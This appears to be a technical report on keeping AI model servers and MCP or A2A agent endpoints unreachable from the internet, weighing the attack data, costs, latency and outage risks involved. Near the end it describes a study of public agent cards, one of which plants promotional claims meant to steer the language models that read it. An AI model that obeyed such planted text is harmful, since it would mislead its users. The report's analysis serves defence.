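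Owners of Citrix NetScaler gateways had a similar problem, and installing every update promptly would not have protected them. Attackers used two flaws for weeks before Citrix fixed them (Kovacs, 2026, *Government, Finance Orgs Targeted in Weeks-Long NetScaler Zero-Day Attacks*). Within days they were exploiting another flaw on fully updated machines (Kovacs, 2026, *Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier*).

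The SonicWall flaw that Kovacs (2026) describes in *SonicWall Patches Exploited SonicOS Vulnerability That Weakens VPN Logins* was narrower because the attacker needed working credentials for one login method. The attacker could use them to avoid the checks of a stricter method, including its second factor. A company might have wrongly thought that every VPN user had to pass the stricter checks.

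VulnCheck found that most makers of network edge devices, which include firewalls and VPN gateways, had newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Its list includes Cisco, Palo Alto, Fortinet and Check Point.

A break-in at the gateway can also be hard to notice because, according to Mandiant, these devices can't run the software companies use to detect intruders on laptops and servers. Attackers have used the devices' built-in functions to record passing traffic and collect passwords from unencrypted connections. If employees reach Ollama over plain HTTP, an intruder on the gateway could read their prompts in the same way.

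A stranger couldn't have started the Ivanti attack on a gateway that single-packet authorization kept silent. But the program that checks the signed packets also has to process data from strangers, as do overlay routers and identity-aware proxies, and a flaw in any of them could be just as serious. The VPN cases don't show that these alternatives are safer, because attackers have more reason to study products that thousands of large organisations use. An overlay relay may still limit the damage if it can't decrypt traffic and doesn't decide who may connect, because an intruder there gains much less than on a VPN gateway.

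### From disclosure to exploitation

Hiding is most useful between the day attackers learn of a flaw and the day the owner installs the fix. Several companies publish figures on how soon attackers act, but they count different things.

Rapid7's figures cover serious flaws that attackers started exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) uses data from about 500,000 servers and covers only flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet. VulnCheck counts every flaw, old or new, that became known to be exploited in the first half of the year. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, gives CrowdStrike's figures for flaws with published code that shows how to exploit them.

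| Company | Flaws counted | How soon attackers exploited them |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Those with published exploit code | 91% within 48 hours of publication; the fastest in 35 minutes |
| Rapid7 | 43 | Three days on average; 71% within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332 | 36% within a day; 63% within a week |
| VulnCheck | 495 | 23% by the day of publication; half within 80 days |

VulnCheck's median of 80 days is much longer than Rapid7's average of three, probably in part because 148 of VulnCheck's flaws were more than a year old when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. CrowdSec's figures are probably the closest match for a model server on the internet because they leave out flaws that attackers can't reach remotely.

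All these figures overstate the danger of a typical flaw because they are based on flaws that attackers exploited (CrowdStrike's presumably are too). Most flaws are never exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added only 14 exploited flaws to its list for every 1,000 new flaws published.

The evidence is mixed on whether attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the share of flaws exploited on or before the day they were published also fell, from 29% to 23%.

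It is also unclear how much AI has contributed. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' use of generative models as industrial in scale. But Rapid7 found that only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter mentioned AI as a working part of an attack, and VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. These counts end before CISA's alert of 30 November, which described numerous incidents involving AI hacking tools, so they may understate the problem.

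Owners fix flaws much more slowly than attackers exploit them. Organisations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a Moody's study covered in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). CISA now gives US federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws in exposed systems. CrowdSec reports that more than a third of the attacks it tracks begin before most of those three days have passed.

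In one case, CrowdSec saw attackers using a flaw 42 days before researchers published it. No patching schedule could have been fast enough, but strangers could not have used the flaw on a server they couldn't reach. The owner still has to update the gateway just as quickly.

### A simple model of the remaining risk

A short formula shows how these two questions, how attacks begin and how often the hiding layer fails, work together. Let s be the share of compromises that start with a scan when the service is exposed. Let f be the fraction of those that would still happen after the owner hides the service. Hiding has no effect on the other compromises, so the remaining risk, as a share of the original, is:

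(1 − s) + s × f

The layer can fail because of a flaw in a VPN gateway or an ordinary mistake, such as a public endpoint left on, a Docker port that bypasses the firewall, or a tunnel without an access rule. All of these failures count towards f.

These two cases use invented numbers, and in both the hiding layer fails 5% of the time. The first is a small company that runs an Ollama server with no login. Most of its risk comes from strangers who find the server, so s is 0.8. The second is a large company that rents models through cloud accounts and already requires a login. Most of its attackers get in with stolen credentials, so s is 0.1.

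| Invented case | s | f | Calculation | Compromises left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, open Ollama server | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 | 24 |
| Large company, rented models | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 | 90.5 |

Hiding prevents 76 of every 100 compromises at the small company but fewer than 10 at the large one, where even a perfect hiding layer would prevent only 10. The large company would prevent 45 if it instead halved the compromises that don't start with a scan, for example by protecting its cloud credentials better.

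The formula makes hiding look somewhat better than it is. It assumes that attackers who can't find the service give up, but some would try phishing or stolen keys instead. It also leaves out new break-ins that the hiding layer causes. Suppose the large company installs a VPN gateway, and flaws in it let attackers into systems they could not have reached before. If this adds 10 compromises for every 100 the company had originally, the total is 100.5, slightly more than before it hid anything. The formula also counts every compromise equally, although a stolen cloud account may cost far more than a few hours of free prompts.

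Real values of s are hard to find. Mandiant reports that exploited flaws were the most common way into the organisations it investigated in 2025, at 32% of cases, followed by voice phishing (deceptive phone calls) at 11%. But an attacker can pick a target first and look for a flaw afterwards, so not all of the 32% began with a scan.

Google Cloud's figures have a similar problem. Its *Cloud Threat Horizons* report attributes 47.1% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2025 to weak or missing credentials and another 29.4% to configuration mistakes. The first group would include a database with no password, which a scanner may well have found. The report for the second half of the year describes more attacks through unpatched software that customers run themselves and through overly permissive firewall rules, and hiding would help against many of those. Neither Mandiant nor Google Cloud gives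 separate figures for AI services, so an owner would do better to estimate s from the company's own set-up and past incidents.

### Comparing hidden and exposed services

The most direct evidence would be a study comparing how often attackers break into hidden and exposed services. Mandiant, Google Cloud and VulnCheck don't make this comparison because they count incidents or flaws, not services that stayed safe. It is unclear whether anyone else has published such a comparison.

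Simply counting break-ins on hidden and exposed servers could easily mislead. Companies that hide their model servers probably also install updates sooner and manage passwords better, so their servers might be safer even without the hiding. They may also have more valuable data, which attracts more determined attackers. A fair study would compare services with the same software, similar data and the same kind of login, ideally with the hidden ones chosen at random.

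Researchers would also have to look for break-ins in the same way in both groups, because an owner who never checks the logs will report no compromises, as the months-old markers on open Ollama servers suggest. They should count attacks that involve stolen keys, insiders or the gateway itself. Otherwise, they would conclude that hiding had stopped attacks when the attackers had just used another method. Decoys are a poor substitute for real systems because they have no employees to deceive and no real credentials to steal.

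If attackers broke into 10% of exposed services and 5% of hidden ones in a year (also invented numbers), the study would need about 430 services in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A cloud provider could probably find that many among its customers, and could look for a natural experiment where it changed a default setting from public to private.

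## What hiding costs to run

The cost of hiding is easier to estimate than the number of break-ins it prevents, partly because cloud providers publish their prices. For a single model service, the extra network charges can be less than $50 a month. Outages and staff time are harder to price and probably cost most organisations more than the network charges.

### A monthly bill

Suppose a company runs an application on three AWS machines, each in a different availability zone (a separate group of data centres within a region). Each machine has a public address, and the application sends a million prompts a month to Bedrock. The company wants to remove the public addresses and reach Bedrock through a private endpoint instead.

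AWS charges for an endpoint by the hour in each zone, even if nothing uses it. AWS's example for the eastern US uses a price of $0.01 an hour, so an endpoint in three zones costs 3 × 730 × $0.01 = $21.90 in a 730-hour month. Each gigabyte that passes through the endpoint, in either direction, costs another $0.01.

Text is so compact that this second charge hardly matters. A token of English is about four bytes, so a prompt of 1,500 tokens and an answer of 500 come to about 8 kilobytes, or perhaps 20 with formatting and headers. A million such exchanges total 20 GB, which costs $0.20. An application that streams its answers a word or two at a time wraps each piece separately, which adds data, but even ten times as much would cost only $2.

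Without public addresses, the machines need another way to download updates, such as a NAT gateway. A gateway costs $0.045 an hour plus $0.045 per gigabyte, and needs its own public address. AWS charges $0.005 an hour for each public IPv4 address, or $3.65 a month. The table assumes 50 GB of updates.

| Monthly charge | Endpoint only | With one NAT gateway | With a NAT gateway in each zone |
|---|---|---|---|
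| Private endpoint in three zones | $21.90 | $21.90 | $21.90 |
| Prompts and replies, 20 GB | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| NAT gateway hours | – | $32.85 | $98.55 |
| Updates, 50 GB | – | $2.25 | $2.25 |
| Public addresses for NAT gateways | – | $3.65 | $10.95 |
| Three public addresses removed | −$10.95 | −$10.95 | −$10.95 |
| **Extra cost** | **$11.15** | **$49.90** | **$122.90** |

The middle column omits a charge of less than a dollar for updates that cross between zones. By comparison, one A100 chip costs $2,190 a month at $3 an hour, the lower of the two prices in Oligo's report on Ray.

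The company could spend less by putting the endpoint in only one zone. AWS (2022) stopped charging for traffic that crosses zones on its way to a private endpoint, so that endpoint could serve all three machines for $7.30. But a failure in that zone would cut the whole application off from its model.

A company that uses all four of Bedrock's endpoints in three zones pays $87.60 a month before data charges. With ten virtual networks, it would pay $876 if each network had its own set of endpoints. The company can save money by sharing one set among the networks, but someone then has to maintain the routes and DNS records that sharing requires.

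A private endpoint rarely pays for itself through lower data charges. If the company's Bedrock traffic already goes through a NAT gateway, moving it to an endpoint saves $0.035 per gigabyte. The endpoint's hourly charges add up to $21.90 a month, so the company saves money only if it sends more than 626 GB a month, or about 31 million exchanges of 20 kilobytes.

### Weights cost more to move than prompts

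A company that runs its own model also has to move the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, as much data as seven million of those text exchanges. Downloading it once costs $6.30 in data charges through a NAT gateway, or $1.40 through a private endpoint like the one in the example.

These charges grow if the company starts new machines whenever demand rises. A thousand downloads a month would cost $6,300 through the NAT gateway and $1,400 through the endpoint. The company can avoid both charges by keeping a copy of the weights in S3, AWS's storage service, in the same region as its machines and downloading it through a free type of endpoint that AWS offers for S3. If the weights are in another region, the transfer adds $0.02 per gigabyte in AWS's example, or $2.80 per download.

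Operators should also avoid downloading model weights through any relay or VPN gateway that carries users' prompts. On a one-gigabit-per-second link, a 140 GB download takes almost 19 minutes and can slow all other traffic.

### Paying by the user

AWS's endpoint charges don't depend on how many people use the application. Services that give employees access through a relay or an identity-aware proxy usually charge per user. If a service charged $7 per user a month, it would cost $1,400 a month for 200 employees and $70 for ten. Some vendors have free plans for small teams.

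The two products do different jobs, so the cheaper one is not always a substitute. If only the application calls the model, the company has no reason to pay for 200 users. If employees connect to the model themselves, the company has to pay for a VPN or another way into the network in addition to the private endpoint.

Single-packet authorization and WireGuard need no subscription, because the software is free and can run on the model server. The server keeps its public address, which costs $3.65 a month on AWS. A company can also run OpenZiti or an identity-aware proxy without paying per user, but it needs at least one public machine for the relay or proxy, and a second if the service must keep running when the first fails. The main expense for all these options is staff time for maintenance.

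### Delay

Whether people notice the delay that hiding adds depends on how long the model takes anyway. Consider a 70-billion-parameter model on two A100 chips, which together can perform at most 624 trillion operations a second. Processing a prompt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,500-token prompt needs:

2 × 70 × 10^9 × 1,500 = 2.1 × 10^14 operations.

At half the chips' peak speed, the first token appears after about 0.67 seconds. Each later token takes 35 milliseconds, because the chips have to read all 140 GB of weights from memory at about 4,000 GB a second. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 18 seconds. A server handling many requests at once would usually take longer.

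A relay adds delay mainly by lengthening the route. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so an extra 1,000 kilometres each way adds at least 10 milliseconds to every round trip. A caller who opens a new encrypted connection usually waits for three round trips: one to open the connection, one to agree on encryption keys, and one to send the prompt and receive the first token.

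| Cause of delay | Time added before the first token | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| SDP gateway | 7 ms measured, 119 ms calculated | Singh and colleagues' laboratory test |
| NHP handshake | About 30 ms at best | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Relay that adds 1,000 km each way | At least 30 ms | Distance |
| Relay that adds 6,000 km each way | At least 180 ms | Distance |
| Gateway that chooses a model by the prompt's meaning | 20–550 ms | OpenZiti |

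The NHP and OpenZiti figures come from organisations that promote the technology. A private endpoint in the same region barely changes the distance data travels, so it should add very little latency. In the Microsoft community article on private Azure OpenAI services, kirankumar_manchiwar04 lists low latency as a benefit but gives no measurements.

Most people using a chatbot wouldn't notice any of these delays except perhaps the longest. Even a transatlantic detour adds only 180 milliseconds, about the time the model takes to produce five tokens. The delay also occurs only once per answer, because the server sends each token without waiting for a reply from the caller's machine.

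The delay matters more for programs that make many short requests. An agent that calls a model 100 times in a row through the distant relay would take 18 seconds longer if it opened a new connection each time, or about six seconds longer if it reused one. Some small models, such as those that sort text into categories, can answer in 20 milliseconds, and even the nearer relay would more than double that time. A company with such a workload would do better with a relay close to its servers or a design that connects devices directly.

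### When a name leads nowhere

Private endpoints depend on private DNS records, and a mistake in these records can cut off an application that was working. In *DNS OverDoS* (2026), Golan Myers of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this happens on Azure. Myers's example uses a storage account, but the same problem can affect a hosted OpenAI model:

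1. An application in one virtual network calls the model at its public endpoint. Azure looks up the model's name in public DNS and returns a public address.
2. Another team creates a private endpoint for the same model in a second network.
3. Someone links the first network to a private DNS zone for that type of service, but the zone has no record for the model.
4. Azure now looks for the name in the private zone and finds nothing. The application can't connect, although the public endpoint still works and nobody has changed the model or the application.

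An administrator trying to improve security can cause such an outage, as can a vendor's product that installs private endpoints to scan a customer's resources. An intruder with enough permissions could cause one on purpose. Unit 42 estimates that more than 5% of Azure storage accounts are configured in a way that allows the problem, and that most Azure environments have at least one susceptible OpenAI account. These are estimates of configurations at risk, not of actual outages.

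Microsoft offers a partial remedy, a setting that makes Azure try public DNS when the private zone has no record. This restores the connection if the public endpoint accepts the traffic, but the owner may have added the private endpoint to stop using the public one. Administrators can instead add the missing record by hand, which becomes laborious in a large network. Unit 42 provides search queries that help them find networks and resources at risk.

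A small experiment suggests that the order of the steps matters. *Private Endpoint Cutover and DNS Negative Caching* describes the experiment, which used an Azure storage account and a test application set up in April 2026. Linking a DNS zone before it had a record made lookups fail. More than 20 lookups failed in about 40 seconds, but the first one after the record was added succeeded, although the author had expected Azure to cache the failures for 5 to 60 minutes.

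The author recommends avoiding the gap by creating the record before linking the zone. The test covered one application in one region with Azure's default DNS service, so recovery could be slower where a company runs its own DNS servers or its software caches failed lookups.

DNS can also send traffic to the wrong machine. Unit 42's *Lost in Resolution* describes a 2024 flaw that let several customers give their Azure OpenAI services the same name, test.openai.azure.com. The name resolved to an address at an internet provider unrelated to Microsoft, so an attacker listening there might have received prompts and API keys. Unit 42 reported the problem on 28 October and found it fixed two days later. Private endpoints didn't cause the flaw, but it shows why an operator should check that a name resolves to the expected address, not just that it resolves.

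The other approaches depend less on private DNS. A client using single-packet authorization or WireGuard can store the server's address, and most overlays keep their own list of service names. A public gateway uses public DNS, which anyone can test from outside the company.

### When the relay or login service fails

Callers can lose access to a hidden model that is running normally if the relay or the login service fails. If the model, the relay and the login service are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are available at once 0.999³, or about 99.7%, of the time. Callers can then expect about 2.2 hours without access in a month, compared with 44 minutes if they depended on the model alone.

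*Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes how the failure of a storage system run partly by another cloud company stopped all identity-based logins through Access, the Cloudflare product that checks users before they reach an application. Access couldn't retrieve its rules or information about users to check these logins, so it refused them. Cloudflare designed Access to "fail closed", or refuse logins it can't check, because letting everyone in would defeat its purpose.

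Programs that logged in with service tokens or mutual TLS certificates were unaffected, so a company's overnight job could have kept calling the model while its staff were locked out. But this would not have helped customers of Cloudflare's own hosted models, because all requests to those failed too.

The outage in November 2025 began with a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that a change to database permissions doubled the file's size, and the software that handles customers' traffic failed when it tried to load the larger file. Most people could not log in through Access for about an hour and a half, although those already logged in could continue.

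Similar failures continued in 2026. APIStatus.watch, which copies notices from companies' status pages, recorded login problems at Cloudflare's service for US government customers (*Cloudflare outage on Oct 16, 2026*, 2026). Four days later, it recorded a larger fault that affected traffic subject to rules about users' identity (*Cloudflare outage on Oct 20, 2026*, 2026).

| Date | What stopped working | Duration |
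|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | All identity-based logins through Access | 2 hours 28 minutes for the whole outage |
| 18 November 2025 | Most new logins through Access | About an hour and a half |
| 16 October 2026 | Logins to applications behind the US government service | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 20 October 2026 | Traffic under rules that depend on identity | 3 hours 12 minutes until Cloudflare closed the incident |

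In the last case, Cloudflare had restored logins about 45 minutes before it closed the incident.

Cloudflare (2026) reported that a new release of Access caused a problem for automated callers on 19 November 2026. The release had removed a field from the tokens Access issues to programs, so applications that checked these tokens strictly could reject legitimate callers. Cloudflare reversed the change.

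Other companies' services have failed too. Pingoru, another outage tracker, reports in *Service Impact to All DPs Data Center* (2026) that Netskope, which filters companies' traffic through its own network, had a certificate problem on 21 October that affected its services in Europe, Asia and the Americas. APIStatus.watch's *Is Tailscale Down?* (2026) lists 11 incidents at Tailscale between early September and late November, typically lasting 44 minutes. In the longest one it describes, public names for Tailscale's Funnel service failed to resolve for two days.

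The effect of such incidents depends on the design. If two Tailscale devices have a direct link, they can usually keep using it while the company's central server is down. A model that callers can reach only through Funnel becomes unavailable to anyone who can't look up its name.

Public gateways also depend on a login service. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage caused sign-in failures at CYPHER Learning, an education platform whose customers can log in with Microsoft 365 accounts (Pingoru, *MIcrosoft 365 Authentication Issues*, 2026). A public address can also become unreachable, as when Cloudflare accidentally withdrew the internet routes to some customers' addresses (Tuber and Trumic, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, 2026).

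These outages therefore result mainly from relying on one outside company, whether or not the model is hidden. A server that checks signed packets or WireGuard keys needs no outside login service, although a fault in its own software or configuration can still lock everyone out.

People may also switch off their protection during a long outage. During the November 2025 outage, some Cloudflare customers sent visitors directly to their own websites, which may have exposed them to attacks that Cloudflare normally blocks, according to Krebs on Security (2025). An operator who opens a port to a hidden Ollama server to get around an outage lets strangers use the model without logging in, and may forget to close the port later.

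The only general estimate of downtime costs cited here comes from Splunk, a Cisco business that sells monitoring software. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) gives Splunk's figure as $15,000 a minute for the world's 2,000 largest companies. At that rate, the June 2025 outage would have cost one company about $2.2 million. Losing an internal chatbot would normally cost much less, but a company that sells a product built on a model could lose orders throughout the outage.

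### The extra burdens of NHP

NHP, the newer protocol for opening a port after authentication, has operating problems that a simpler signed-packet system avoids. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that on slow connections, such as satellite links, the port may close before the caller connects.

How serious this is depends on the time allowed. A round trip through a high-orbit satellite takes about 0.6 seconds, so a caller would often miss a one-second opening but should normally connect within 30 seconds, even after losing a packet or two. Chen's four-hour sessions almost eliminate this problem but prolong the shared-address problem. The alliance suggests adjusting the time allowed to suit the measured speed of each connection.

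If the NHP-Server fails, callers cannot start or renew sessions. The alliance recommends spare servers, stored authentication tokens, or a local controller that can take over. Each helps during an outage but gives the operator another system to secure. Stored tokens, for example, could let someone in after the company has withdrawn their access.

Managing keys is another burden. NHP can use ordinary certificates or identity-based cryptography, in which a readable name, such as an email address, serves as the public key. Identity-based cryptography makes keys easier to distribute because callers don't have to look up each person's public key. However, a central key generator creates everyone's private keys, so an intruder who controls it can impersonate any user. The alliance suggests using certificates where the risk is highest, so some organisations would have to run both systems.

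The alliance advises organisations to introduce NHP in phases and to budget for training, automation and infrastructure. It expects savings elsewhere, such as from simpler audits, but gives no figures for the costs or the savings. A small team with one model server would probably spend more on NHP than it could save.

### Staff time

The Microsoft community article gives an idea of how much work a private endpoint takes. kirankumar_manchiwar04 needs seven steps for one Azure OpenAI service:

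1. Create a virtual network with two subnets.
2. Create the OpenAI resource.
3. Turn off public access.
4. Create the private endpoint.
5. Set up private DNS.
6. Test the name and the connection.
7. Connect the application.

The article lists two DNS zones as required, but its instructions create only one. Someone who follows them exactly could end up with the kind of missing record that Unit 42 warns about. An experienced engineer could probably finish the work in an afternoon and use a script to repeat it for other services. Later changes may take more time, because each new network or application needs the right links and records.

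The four approaches divide the continuing work differently.

| Event | Private network | Signed packet | Outbound connector | Public gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee joins | Set up VPN access | Install a client program and a key | Create an identity and usually install software | Create an account, and install a certificate if the gateway checks devices |
| An employee leaves | Close the VPN account | Delete the employee's key | Revoke the identity | Close the account |
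| An automated build needs the model | Run the build inside the network | Give it a key and send a packet before connecting | Give it a temporary identity | Give it a token or certificate |
| A caller can't connect | Check DNS, routes and firewall rules | Read the server's log | Check the connector, relay and rules | Read the error message and the gateway's log |

Shared keys make it much harder to remove someone's access when they leave. If 20 people use the same key for single-packet authorization and one of them leaves, the company has to replace the key on the server and 19 laptops. If each person has a separate key, the company only has to delete the key of the person who left. It also has to replace keys after a laptop theft, and should replace them regularly in case someone has copied one unnoticed.

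Automated builds often run on rented machines that exist for a few minutes and have a different address each time, so a firewall rule that admits one fixed address won't work for them. The company can run its own build machines inside the private network, but then has to update and secure them. It can instead give each build a short-lived identity, and someone has to fix the identity system when it fails.

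Debugging takes longer when the person doing it is outside the network. On Azure, a name lookup from an engineer's laptop returns the public address even if the private endpoint works, so the engineer has to repeat the test from a machine inside the network. Outside support staff need temporary access. An ordinary uptime monitor on the internet can't check whether a hidden model is working, so the company has to put a monitor inside the network or give an outside one credentials.

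A server that ignores unauthorised packets is especially hard to debug, because the caller gets no reply, whatever made the connection fail. Finding the cause usually takes someone who can read the server's log, and a fault in the hiding software may stop that person from logging in too.

Vendors disagree about which approach reduces the work. Siddiqui (2019), in *Software Defined Perimeter – a Modern VPN with Traditional Challenges*, argued that companies using a software-defined perimeter still have to open their firewalls to its gateways and maintain the rules. Siddiqui wrote for Akamai, which sells identity-aware proxies instead, but a proxy needs a firewall rule too. The objection applies to gateways that accept inbound connections, but not to outbound connectors.

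### Emergency access

Operators need a backup route to the model server, and it shouldn't depend on the same relay or login service as the normal route. During Cloudflare's June 2025 outage, the emergency override for disconnecting its software on customers' devices failed along with the software's other functions because they all relied on the same storage.

Cloudflare had the same problem internally because it protects its systems with its own access products. A network-wide outage could block its engineers from the tools they needed to fix it. Cloudflare acknowledges that its emergency routes used to be open to only a handful of people and reached few of its tools. It reviewed and expanded those routes in a recovery programme completed in 2026.

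A small company could keep a separate WireGuard connection to its model server, or use the remote console that many hosting companies provide. At least two people should be able to log in this way, and they should test the route regularly. Because the route also bypasses the normal checks, the company has to protect it at least as carefully as the normal route and record every use.

### Weighing the cost against a loss

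Staff time can easily cost more than the network. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends four hours a month on the middle design in the AWS example. The labour costs $400 a month, eight times the network charges, and the two together come to about $5,400 a year.

Google reported that fraudulent AI charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some LLMjacking cases. To cover its cost, hiding would have to reduce the company's chance of a loss that size by 5.4 percentage points a year. If the company counted only the network charges, it would get a break-even point of 0.6 points, which is far too low. The company should count only the thefts that a private endpoint could have stopped.

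## Who else needs to reach or see the service

Some of the requests a company wants to allow come from machines it doesn't run. If an employee asks Claude or ChatGPT to look something up in the company's ticketing system, the request comes from Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, even when the employee is on the company network.

### Assistants that connect from outside

Claude connects to a company's MCP server from Anthropic's cloud, even when the employee uses the desktop application, according to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*. The server therefore has to accept connections over the public internet on port 443. A server behind a VPN fails even if the employee's laptop can reach it. OpenAI tells developers testing a server with ChatGPT to use either a public HTTPS endpoint or OpenAI's private tunnel.

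A server can meet Anthropic's requirement without being exposed to scanners, because a firewall can admit Anthropic's addresses and drop all other traffic. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists two ranges for outgoing requests, 160.79.104.0/21 and 153.61.208.0/20, which together hold 6,144 addresses, or about one in 600,000 of the usable IPv4 addresses. An ordinary scanner therefore gets no reply. *IP addresses* is the better source for the ranges, because Anthropic's *Network requirements*, written for a beta product called Claude Tag, gives only the first one and refers readers to the full list.

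OpenAI publishes separate lists of the IP addresses used for ChatGPT's connections and by its cloud coding agent. *IP egress ranges* warns that the addresses can change and advises owners to update their firewalls automatically. Automatic updates may still miss some addresses, since in 2026 a customer reported seven missing from the ChatGPT list (msandersfresha, in *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*). Another poster identified similar traffic by the software name in its requests, but anyone can fake that name, so it is unclear how much of the traffic was OpenAI's.

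Address rules also let in anyone who shares an approved address, as single-packet authorization does in a shared office, but on a much larger scale. Anthropic's customers all share its address ranges, and it doesn't offer dedicated addresses. Someone with a free Claude account can add a custom connector. A stranger who knows the server's name could therefore have Claude connect to it from an approved address, so the server still needs a login.

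ChatGPT also presents a client certificate, which OpenAI's *Authentication* describes. The certificate is better evidence of a request coming from ChatGPT than an IP address is, but it doesn't identify the user.

### One request from Claude

Suppose the ticketing system has an MCP server at tickets.example.com, and the firewall admits only Anthropic's ranges. The troubleshooting advice in Anthropic's *Troubleshoot your connector* shows what happens when an employee connects for the first time:

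1. **Name lookup.** Anthropic's servers look up tickets.example.com in public DNS. If any of the addresses they get back is private, they stop before sending a request, and the company's logs show nothing. The name also needs an IPv4 address, so the company can't rely on the vast IPv6 address space to hide the server.
2. **Connection.** Claude connects to port 443, and the firewall admits it.
3. **Refusal with directions.** The server rejects the request because it has no token. The reply points to a small file that names the company's login service. Anthropic's servers have to be able to reach that service too.
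4. **Sign-in.** The employee signs in through a browser and approves the access. The login service gives Claude a token meant for this server only. If the service takes more than 10 seconds to begin its reply, the connection fails.
5. **Tool call.** Claude sends the request for open tickets with the token attached. The server checks the token and returns the tickets.

If the firewall admitted everyone, a stranger could reach step 3 and learn that the server exists and where its users log in.

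### Private tunnels to the laboratories

Both companies now offer a way to avoid the public address, using the same outbound-only design as overlay networks. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a program that runs inside the customer's network and repeatedly checks OpenAI for waiting requests. It passes each request to the private MCP server and returns the response over an outgoing connection.

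Anthropic's version uses two programs. One keeps a connection open to Cloudflare's network, and the other decrypts each request and forwards it to the right server. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* explains that only the customer holds the private key, so Cloudflare can't read the requests the way it can by default with an ordinary public tunnel. Cloudflare can still see the timing and volume of the traffic. Anthropic warns that someone who stole both the tunnel's token and a private key could impersonate the customer's end and read requests, including login tokens.

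A tunnel keeps out a laboratory's other customers better than an address rule does. Anthropic takes responsibility for sending Claude's requests only to tunnels that belong to the customer's own organisation, and OpenAI ties each tunnel to chosen organisations and workspaces. But a tunnel doesn't identify the employee to the MCP server, so the employee still has to sign in. OpenAI's tunnel doesn't automatically carry traffic to the login service, so sign-in can fail if that service is private too.

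| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published addresses | Two ranges, which won't change without notice | Lists that can change |
| Private tunnel | Research preview, by request | Available for private connections |
| Who carries the tunnel's traffic | Cloudflare, in encrypted form | OpenAI |
| When a public address is still necessary | If the customer has no access to the preview | If the developer wants to list a plugin publicly |

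Anthropic offers its preview without any commitment on uptime or support and may withdraw it, so a company that depends on it should keep another route ready. Other AI companies are adopting the same design. Replit, which makes an AI coding service, introduced tunnels to private databases and internal tools in November 2026 (Cuoci, 2026, *Securely connect Replit to your private network*).

### Agents that advertise themselves

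Tunnels suit a company that already knows who will call its service. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is also meant for callers the company doesn't know in advance. It lets one organisation's AI agent hand a task to another's. So that others can find an agent, its operator publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's skills, address and login method, at a fixed path on the agent's website.

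Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, recommends keeping the agent card public and requiring a login only where the agent accepts tasks. If clients need a token to fetch the card, new ones can't discover the agent.

Few organisations seem to rely on public discovery yet. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) requested the file from 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. It may have missed agents on subdomains, and it couldn't count cards in private registries.

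Public cards also create a risk for the agents that read them, because the text goes straight into a language model. The team judged 27 of the 310 cards suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included a claim that its agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tasks. When the team had GPT-5.5 screen the collection, it flagged 25 of these 28 cards, but also 14 of the 282 harmless ones. A digital signature on a card proves who published it, but not that its claims are true.

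A company can advertise an agent and still keep strangers from connecting to it, because the card and the agent can be on different machines. A freight company with an agent that quotes prices could do it this way:

1. The company puts a short card on its ordinary website. The card describes the agent and links to a page where customers can apply for access. A2A requires a card to list an address, so the company gives one that works only inside its overlay network.
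2. A customer applies, and the company creates an identity for the customer's agent.
3. The customer's agent uses this identity to request a fuller card from a registry. *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes registries that return different cards depending on who is asking.
4. The overlay admits the customer's agent, which then logs in to the quoting agent and sends its request.

In the terms used earlier, the quoting agent is discoverable throughout but reachable only after step 2.

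Researchers have proposed more specialised versions. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (2025) describes an index called NANDA, in which a brief entry can point to a private page of details. In *SD Agent*, Nandakumar and Jennings proposed signed cards that let an agent reveal selected details. Their draft has expired, and a newer one has replaced it.

All of these arrangements give up some convenience. An unknown agent can't send the freight company work at midnight if a person has to approve it first. A company that wants this kind of business needs a public gateway, with the checks that any public model API needs.

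### What outsiders lose

Hiding a service also affects people who never intended to use it. Shadowserver sends free reports about exposed machines to network owners and national response teams, and Censys and Rapid7 publish counts of them. They can't report or count a server that doesn't answer their scans.

The owner of a hidden Ollama server no longer needs a warning that strangers can use it, but outsiders also won't tell the owner that it runs a version with a known flaw. An intruder on a colleague's laptop could still exploit that flaw. Hiding servers also makes the public statistics harder to interpret. As with OpenClaw's control panels, a fall in the count may mean only that owners closed a port.

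How much a lost warning matters depends on whether owners act on warnings. Durumeric, Li and colleagues tested this in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) with about 150,000 machines still vulnerable to the Heartbleed flaw. They first emailed the operators of a randomly chosen half. Before they emailed the rest, the patching rate was 39.5% in the first group and 26.8% in the second.

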